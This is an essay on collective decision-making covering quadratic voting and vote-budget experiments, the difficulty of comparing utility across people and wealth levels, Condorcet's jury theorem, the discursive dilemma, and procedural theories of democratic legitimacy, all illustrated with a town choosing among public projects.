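Goeree and Zhang tested quadratic bidding against majority voting with 250 students in Zurich. In each round, a computer assigned every group member a preferred alternative out of two and a stake, which was 10 points with a probability of three quarters and 70 points otherwise. Members won their stake if their alternative prevailed and lost it if it didn't. For 20 rounds, each group used both methods. In the bidding method, members paid for their votes and received the average of what the others had paid. The group then chose, by majority vote, which method to use for another 20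 rounds.

| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains lost under majority voting | 22% | 28% |
| Gains lost under quadratic bidding | 7% | 13% |

Of the 20 groups of eleven, 18 chose bidding for the remaining rounds. Bidding was not perfectly efficient, mainly because members with 10 points at stake bought too many votes. These members still benefited most from the change, because the refunds moved points from people who bought many votes to people who bought few.

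Majority voting does badly here because three quarters of the voters hardly care. Goeree and Zhang prove that in a large electorate where neither side has an advantage beforehand, majority voting achieves a share of the possible gains equal to the average stake divided by the square root of the average squared stake. That share is 25/36.1 = 69% with these stakes, and would be 100% if everyone's stake were the same.

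A simpler remedy is available when the stakes on each side are already known. In another of their examples, 40% of voters favour higher school spending and care about it three times as much as the opponents care about keeping it unchanged. The town could require a 75% majority to keep spending low. The opponents would fall short, and the increase would pass without anyone having to buy a vote. But the town must know the three-to-one ratio to set this threshold, and quadratic voting is meant for cases where it doesn't.

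Quadratic voting needs a reliable list of voters, because a voter can buy votes more cheaply by splitting money among several accounts. Spending 100 dollars from one account buys 10 votes, but spreading it over 25 accounts buys 2 votes in each, or 50 in all. Splitting an amount equally among n accounts multiplies the votes by √n. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) studies this problem in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Under a square-root rule, a member with 100 times as many tokens as another should get only 10 times the votes, but can recover the rest of the advantage by opening more accounts. A rich voter in a town could gain a similar advantage by paying for other people's votes.

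### Budgets of votes instead of money

The political scientist Robert Dahl described the "Problem of Intensity" in 1956. He thought an intense minority should sometimes prevail over an indifferent majority, but saw no practical way to arrange this, partly because intensity is hard to observe. Vote budgets are meant to solve this problem without using money.

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. People face a series of decisions and may save votes from one to use on another. In a simple version, each person has one ordinary vote on every issue and one bonus vote to use on any issue. Suppose five residents vote on two issues. Three mildly favour a proposal on the first issue, and two strongly oppose it. If the two opponents use their bonus votes there while the other three save theirs for the second issue, the proposal fails by 4 votes to 3. Because each person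 has only one bonus vote, they have a reason to use it on the issue they care about most.

In laboratory tests, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, found that subjects cast more votes when more was at stake. The subjects did not calculate the best strategy exactly, but the results were almost as efficient as theory predicted.

The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein extended the idea in 2007. If a council knows that people feel strongly about a quarter of its decisions, it can let each resident mark exactly 10 of 40 similar decisions as important. A resident who falsely marks one decision has to leave out another that really matters to them. With enough decisions, marking honestly is nearly the best strategy and residents get nearly all of the possible gains, but the council has to know beforehand how often people feel strongly.

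In Macías's version, "pay as you win", only those who get their way lose the votes they cast, and those votes are shared equally among all participants. If 100 residents decide an issue and the winning side used 120 votes, everyone receives 1.2 new votes. A minority that keeps losing thus accumulates votes until it can win something it cares about. In *Democracy beyond majoritarianism*, Macías reports that simulations came close to the best possible total, but that he has no theorems. He also points out that the method suits unrelated decisions, while real policies interact. A town might, for example, waste votes by approving a new road and separately rejecting the bridge it leads to.

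Quadratic prices can be combined with a budget too. Each person receives, say, 100 credits to spend on several issues, and v votes on an issue cost v² credits. A voter who believes that every vote has the same effect will again buy votes in proportion to the stakes. Since the squares of the votes must add up to 100, a voter with stakes s₁ to sₖ buys

10·sⱼ / √(s₁² + … + sₖ²)

votes on issue j. With stakes of 3 and 4, for example, the voter buys 6 votes on one issue and 8 on the other, which costs 36 + 64 credits.

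Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested simplified versions of storable votes and quadratic voting on four proposals being prepared for California's 2016 ballot. The proposals concerned bilingual teaching, immigration checks by the police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. Californians recruited online first voted in the usual way and divided 100 points among the proposals by importance. Then 306 of them used a bonus vote, the simplified form of storable votes. Another 313 used the simplified form of quadratic voting, choosing between four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 and one of weight 2. Total weight falls as voters concentrate on fewer proposals, which imitates the quadratic rule.

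All the methods gave the same four results. In the quadratic group, the immigration proposal lost by 136 to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 to 124.4 when people used the weighted votes. To see what might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new samples from each group of respondents. They measured success on a scale where 0% means deciding at random and 100% means always choosing the side with more points.

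| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible gains | 85% | 98% |
| Share under majority voting, same respondents | 71% | 94% |

The gains are modest, and the differences between the methods are not statistically significant. Minorities also sometimes won when they shouldn't have. The total fell in 11% of the samples with a minority victory under storable votes, and in 31% under quadratic voting. One reason is that 40% of the quadratic group chose the single heavy vote, when only 24% should have, judging by their own points.

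### Credits in surveys

Researchers have also used vote credits to measure opinion in surveys that don't decide policy. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten's *Who cares?* (2025) surveyed 3,551 Americans about ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and a $15 minimum wage. Some respondents rated on an ordinary scale how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy, some also rated how important it was to them, and others spread 100 credits across the ten policies, with n votes on a policy using n² credits. Everyone could then donate part of a $100 lottery prize, if they won it, to a campaign group for or against gun control or immigration.

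On the ordinary scale, many people chose the strongest answer on gun control. The credits distinguished among these people, and those who bought more votes tended to donate more. The credits predicted donations better than the ordinary scale did, while adding a question about importance gave no statistically clear improvement. An earlier randomised comparison, *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), also found that credits gave a clearer picture of the people with the strongest views. But credits are more demanding to use. In the survey by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6% of those using credits dropped out, compared with 1% of the others.

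It is less clear that better measurements lead to better decisions. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias randomly assigned suburbs of Brisbane, Australia, to an ordinary survey or one with credits, and sent the results to city councillors. The councillors' votes tended to follow residents' opinions. A one-point shift in opinion went with a shift in the vote of 0.71 points after ordinary surveys and 0.74 after surveys with credits. That difference is far too small to detect in a pilot with about 25 councillors. Councillors may also vote with their party regardless of the survey results.

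Donations show that one person will give up more than another for a cause, which is a stricter test than an answer on a form. But equal donations don't show that two people care equally. Cavaillé and colleagues ask whether two respondents who each spend 9 credits on 3 votes for a policy care about it equally, and leave the question open.

### What a dollar is worth, and to whom

Payments can give people a reason to report honestly what they would give up, but adding up the dollars assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Suppose a dollar matters a third as much to the first resident as to the other two. The first resident values A at 60 dollars, which is worth 20 on the others' scale. The other two value B at 30 and 20 dollars, or 50 in total. Even when everyone reports honestly, the Clarke–Groves method chooses A because 60 dollars is more than 50, although B has the greater total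 utility.

A much smaller difference than that can change the verdict. A has the greater total only if the first resident's dollar matters more than 50/60, or 83%, as much as the others'. Economists often assume that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the wealth. If everyone shares that utility function, B has the greater total once the first resident is more than 20% richer than the others. But List found that no evidence could replace an assumption like this one, that everyone has the same utility function.

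Quadratic voting with money has the same bias. Let u be the utility a voter gains if their side wins, and m the utility of a dollar to them. The voter now maximises p·u·v − m·v² and buys p·u/(2m) votes. If two voters care equally, the one to whom a dollar is worth less buys more votes. Jevons's hypersensitive resident, whose u and m are both a thousand times larger, buys as many votes as anyone else with the same willingness to pay.

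Tideman and Tullock describe their results as "subject to any given distribution of wealth". The government could deal with inequality through taxes and then count dollars equally in every other decision, as a defender might propose. That may be sensible, and if the taxes made a dollar matter equally to everybody, the sum of dollars would be a sum of utilities. But to know when the taxes had done so, the government would need to compare people's utilities, which is the comparison that dollars were supposed to replace.

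Refunds are a better reply to the charge of unfairness. In Goeree and Zhang's scheme, voters who buy many votes end up paying the other voters, and nearly everybody can expect to do better than under majority voting. A poor resident could therefore have a good reason to accept the method. But accepting it, like accepting a payment not to use a veto, doesn't mean wanting the project that the richer resident's votes secured.

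The choice can greatly affect large-scale decisions. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares two ways of setting a single world price for carbon emissions. One, common in climate economics, uses weights that prevent the model from favouring transfers from rich regions to poor ones. Under certain assumptions about the costs of cutting emissions, this gives the average of the regions' preferred prices, weighted by their wealth. The other maximises total utility and comes close to giving every person an equal vote. For example, if two regions have equal populations, and the richer one has nine times the wealth and wants a price of 40 while the poorer one wants 140, the first method gives 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 140 = 50, and equal votes give 90.

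Money could still serve as a common unit in the sense of Caradonna and Raines, provided that an extra dollar adds the same amount to each person's utility, however rich they are. Otherwise, economists sometimes convert each person's situation into the income that would make them equally well off at some fixed set of prices, and add up the incomes. Caradonna and Raines give an example of two tax reforms that raise the same revenue, where one reform has the larger sum of incomes and the other has the larger sum of comparable utilities. Samuelson called such sums of incomes a "perversion".

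Equal vote budgets remove the advantage of wealth, but they make a similar assumption about people's total stakes. Suppose we could compare the three residents' stakes on one scale. The table adds a second issue that also matters to them, and each resident has 100 credits.

| | Stake in A or B | Stake in the second issue | Votes on A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 60 for A | 80 | 6 for A |
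| Resident 2 | 30 for B | 40 | 6 for B |
| Resident 3 | 20 for B | 0 | 10 for B |

A has the larger total stake, by 60 to 50, but B wins by 16 votes to 6. Resident 1 cares twice as much as resident 2 about both issues but gets the same votes. Resident 3 cares least about the choice between A and B but has nothing else to spend credits on.

A budget of credits is a scale that a group can adopt by agreement. If each issue has two possible results and people's stakes in different issues add up, equal budgets at quadratic prices amount to giving everyone's utilities the same variance over all the combinations of results. Casella and Sanchez asked people to divide 100 points among the issues, which amounts to the zero-one rule, since the difference between winning every issue and losing every issue is 100 for everybody. Their experiment can therefore show how well votes follow people's points,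 but not whether one person's points are worth as much as another's.

Like those scales, vote budgets give results that depend on which issues are listed. A voter with stakes of 3 and 4 in two issues casts 6 and 8 votes on them, but only 2.3 and 3.1 once a third issue with a stake of 12 is added. Anyone who wants to win the first issue could weaken opponents like this voter by adding a proposal they dread.

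Casella and Sanchez note that the problem shrinks if people's total stakes are similar, for example because there are very many issues. A resident who cares little about the park may care a lot about the bus route, and over a hundred decisions such differences will even out if chance decides who has a large stake in which issue. But they won't even out for a resident who uses a wheelchair and depends on the council's pavements, buses and library ramps. That resident gets the same 100 credits as a neighbour who drives everywhere and hardly notices what the council does.

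## Could the people's will be a judgement or a procedure instead of a sum of preferences?

Suppose a neighbour who drives everywhere votes for a ramp at the library because they think everybody in town should be able to get in. A vote count, a ballot of scores and a budget of credits all treat that vote as a weak sign of what the neighbour wants, since the ramp will hardly affect their life. The neighbour could object that they were judging what is good for the town, not reporting a want, and that the strength of their feelings matters no more than a juror's does in deciding whether the accused is guilty.

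### Votes as answers to a question

Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, read Rousseau as treating votes on the general will as judgements. On their reading, he thought that when citizens try to identify the common good and vote accordingly, the assembly's vote is the most reliable guide to it. The philosopher Joshua Cohen defended a similar view in 1986, called an epistemic conception of democracy, in which votes express beliefs about which policy is right, and what makes a policy right doesn't depend on how the vote turns out. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, reports that Cohen thought Riker might be right about a "purely procedural account of the general will".

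If the common good exists independently of the vote, a majority cycle shows only that voting has failed to find the best option, just as contradictory measurements of a field don't show that it has no area. Majorities can cycle in their judgements too, as Ingham points out, but that is a worse problem for people who define the popular will as whatever majorities judge than for people who treat votes as evidence of the common good.

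Condorcet, who discovered the cycle, also explained why votes might be good evidence. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose that n people vote, where n is odd, that each has the same probability p of being right, and that their errors are independent. The probability that a majority is right is then the sum of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is more than one half but less than 1, a majority of three or more voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the probability approaches 1 as n grows.

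| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

We can estimate how reliable a majority is without using utilities. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, we expect about 55.5 correct votes, and the number typically varies by about 5 either way. A majority needs 51 votes, so it is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls more than about 5 below what we expect. The expected lead of correct votes over incorrect ones grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the typical variation grows only in proportion to its square root, so the majority is rarely wrong in a large electorate.

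### When the majority is no wiser

The theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent. If 101 voters copy three opinion leaders, and no leader controls a majority, the town in effect has three voters, and the majority is right 57.5% of the time. Voters can also make the same mistake without copying each other. If everybody trusts the town's only traffic study, and such studies are wrong one time in five, the majority will be right 80% of the time however many people vote.

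In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann see a basic tension between the assumptions that voters are competent and that their errors are independent. They trace the claim that huge groups are infallible to unjustified premises, but defend the milder claim that larger groups are more reliable.

Jeremy Waldron argues in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) that discussion before the vote need not break independence. Persuasion by a neighbour makes a voter better or worse at judging, and we can measure their competence after the discussion. Independence fails when someone votes for an option just because the neighbour does, as happens when people vote in blocs. Grofman and Feld calculate that nine people who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer 73% of the time by simple majority. If five of them first settle their view by an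 internal majority and then vote together, the figure falls to 68%.

The right-hand column of the table shows what happens when voters do worse than chance. Condorcet thought prejudice could cause this, especially in a very large assembly, where few members would be well informed. If 10,001 people are each right 49% of the time, a majority is right only about 2% of the time. Condorcet therefore wanted an unenlightened assembly to decide only matters of security, liberty and property, where people's own interests would inform them, and to elect better-informed representatives to decide the rest.

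There may also be no fact about whether the library serves the town's common good better than the park. David Estlund points out that if the common good depends on how each option ranks in each person's interests, Arrow's theorem applies to it as it does to preferences. If it depends on the size of people's gains and losses, a voter must judge whether what group 2 gains from the library outweighs what groups 1 and 3 lose. That is a comparison of utilities between people, like the one Sara made when she imagined being in each group. If Arrow was right that such comparisons have no meaning, votes based on them can't be evidence of which option is better for the town.

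Grofman and Feld argue that the common good need not depend only on the interests of present residents. It may include the interests of people not yet born, and voters can also judge a set of rules by its general properties instead of its consequences for themselves. But they deny that the public interest is defined for every choice. They follow Rousseau, who thought the general will could operate only on matters that concern everybody. A rule requiring step-free entrances in all public buildings might qualify, since anyone may come to need one, but a decision about how to use one vacant plot might not.

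They also expect that when voters judge by a shared standard, majorities will be larger between options that are further apart in quality, because more voters will notice the difference. If the library is better than the park and the park is better than the road, the library should beat the road by the widest margin. The town's three equal majorities don't fit this pattern however the options are ranked, which suggests that the groups are not answering the same question. Estlund thinks this was Rousseau's main worry about factions. Their members vote on what is good for the faction, so combining their answers pools no knowledge about the town.

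The Condorcet reading of Rousseau is disputed. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* argues that for Rousseau the majority's opinion constitutes the general will and is not merely strong evidence of it. If so, there would be no independent standard of correctness, which the jury theorem requires.

### Weight for knowledge

On the epistemic view, some people's votes can deserve more weight because those people are more likely to be right, not because they care more. If voters judge independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose nine people judge whether a proposed ramp is usable. The one who uses a wheelchair is right 90% of the time, and the other eight are each right 60% of the time. The wheelchair user's vote gets a weight of 2.20 and each other vote gets 0.41, so the wheelchair user's answer should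 stand unless at least seven of the other eight disagree.

This is a good argument for listening to an intense minority when strong needs come with better knowledge. But a neighbour who is an architect and doesn't care about the ramp may deserve the same weight. How much the ramp matters compared with a smoother road is a separate question, and the formula can help with it only if we know who judges such comparisons well.

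On the epistemic view, the neighbours should ask what is good for everyone, including the wheelchair user who can't get into the library. A large stake can then count in their reasoning without any extra votes, but only if they do ask that question. A count of 5,000 votes is the same whether the voters considered the ramp fairly or never thought about it.

### Three judges and two premises

The jury theorem concerns a single question, but the case for a policy usually rests on several. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it.

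| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. List and Pettit call this conflict the discursive dilemma.

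In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so each premise has a majority of two to one. If the group followed the majority's view on each premise, it would make a sacrifice that every member opposes.

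List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't confined to majority voting. They require a rule to accept any consistent and complete sets of individual judgements, treat people alike and always produce a consistent and complete set of collective judgements. The rule must also settle every proposition in the same way, based only on who accepts it. No rule meets all these conditions if the group has to judge two independent premises and their conjunction.

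The table contains the proof for three people. Two judges accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "there was a breach" and two accept "the defendant is not liable". A rule that decides each statement only by its number of supporters, and in the same way each time, must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent, and rejecting them means holding that the defendant is liable although there was neither a contract nor a breach. Condorcet's cycle has the same structure if we treat "the park is better than the library" as a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stronger version of this theorem implies Arrow's theorem for strict rankings.

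Groups can avoid the problem by giving up one of the demands. The court could require more than two thirds of the judges to accept a statement, but then it would decide nothing in this case. It could vote only on the premises, but people may disagree about which statements are premises and which are conclusions.

List and Pettit think that many groups can't avoid the choice, because they have to act consistently over time. Suppose a party's members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If they vote in September on cutting other spending, their earlier votes limit what they can consistently decide, whatever most of them now think. In later work, List and Pettit argue that a group that keeps its judgements consistent in this way is an agent in its own right. Its view on a question depends on its members' views about many questions, not just that one, and on the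 procedure that combines them.

This gives "the town wants a ramp" a meaning that involves no utilities. Suppose the town has resolved that everyone must be able to use its public buildings, and accepts that the library's steps keep some people out. It is then committed to removing the obstacle, even if most residents would vote against paying for it. The wheelchair user can hold the town to its own premises, which may help them more than extra votes would. But this protection depends on which premises the town has adopted. Two towns whose residents hold identical views can also end up with different commitments if they combine those views by different procedures.

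### Legitimate decisions with no will behind them

Procedural accounts drop the idea of a popular will and hold that a decision is legitimate because of how the group reached it. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that what people call the popular will is largely made by those who campaign for votes. He defined democracy as a method in which politicians gain the power to decide by competing for the people's votes. According to Ingham (2013), Riker's complaint that populism is "empty" echoes Schumpeter's objections.

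All Riker wanted from elections was the threat of removal, but that threat restrains officials only if bad conduct makes them more likely to lose. For it to work, the results must carry some information about what voters think, which is easiest to believe when an incumbent faces a single challenger, because majorities can't cycle between two candidates.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four fairness conditions. The rule must handle every combination of votes, treat voters alike and treat the two options alike. Extra support must also never hurt an option, and must break a tie in its favour. With an even number of voters, for example, only the totals matter because voters are treated alike, and an equal split is a tie because the options are treated alike. If one voter then switches sides, the option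 that gains the vote must win, and it must also win with any larger lead.

A coin toss also treats voters and options alike, but it fails because its result doesn't depend on support. Anyone who prefers a vote to a coin toss therefore already thinks that a decision should respond to what people want or believe. But May's theorem doesn't cover the town's choice among three projects, and majority rule doesn't account for how much each resident has at stake.

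Schumpeter's competition for votes leaves more room for intensity of preference. Suppose that 90 of 100 voters mildly oppose paying for ramps but choose between two parties on other grounds and split evenly. The other ten vote only on ramps. A party that promises ramps wins by 55 to 45 if its rival doesn't, so both have a reason to promise them. The ten get their way because they are willing to give up their say on everything else, and nobody has compared their utilities with anyone else's. But the same mechanism would serve ten people who wanted above all to harm a neighbour, and it does nothing for a single resident whose vote no party needs. Schumpeter imagined a country that persecutes Christians, burns witches and slaughters Jews by democratic means, to show that a democratic procedure doesn't make every result worthy of respect.

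In *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, Patty and Penn argue that governing means trading off conflicting goals and that a legitimate government must explain its trade-offs. In their view, at least one choice, though not every choice, can always be explained. In *A Social Choice Theory of Legitimacy* (2014), they treat a legitimate choice as largely inseparable from the sequence of decisions that justifies it.

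For example, in the town's cycle the council could build the park and explain that a majority prefers it to the library, and that the council had ruled out the road because a majority prefers the library to the road. It could explain the library or the road in the same way, but not the empty plot, which loses to everything. These explanations show that the council followed a principle and let the residents check its reasoning, but not that the people want the project.

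A duty to explain helps a minority that officials would otherwise ignore, since a council that refuses the ramp has to name the principle that ranks something else above it. But as The New Rambler's *The Possible Dream* notes, the theory doesn't settle which principles a government should use. If one of them is to seek the greatest total benefit, the council has to compare the ramp's value to one resident with its cost to the others. If the only principle is majority preference, the council can fully explain its refusal without mentioning how much the resident needs the ramp.
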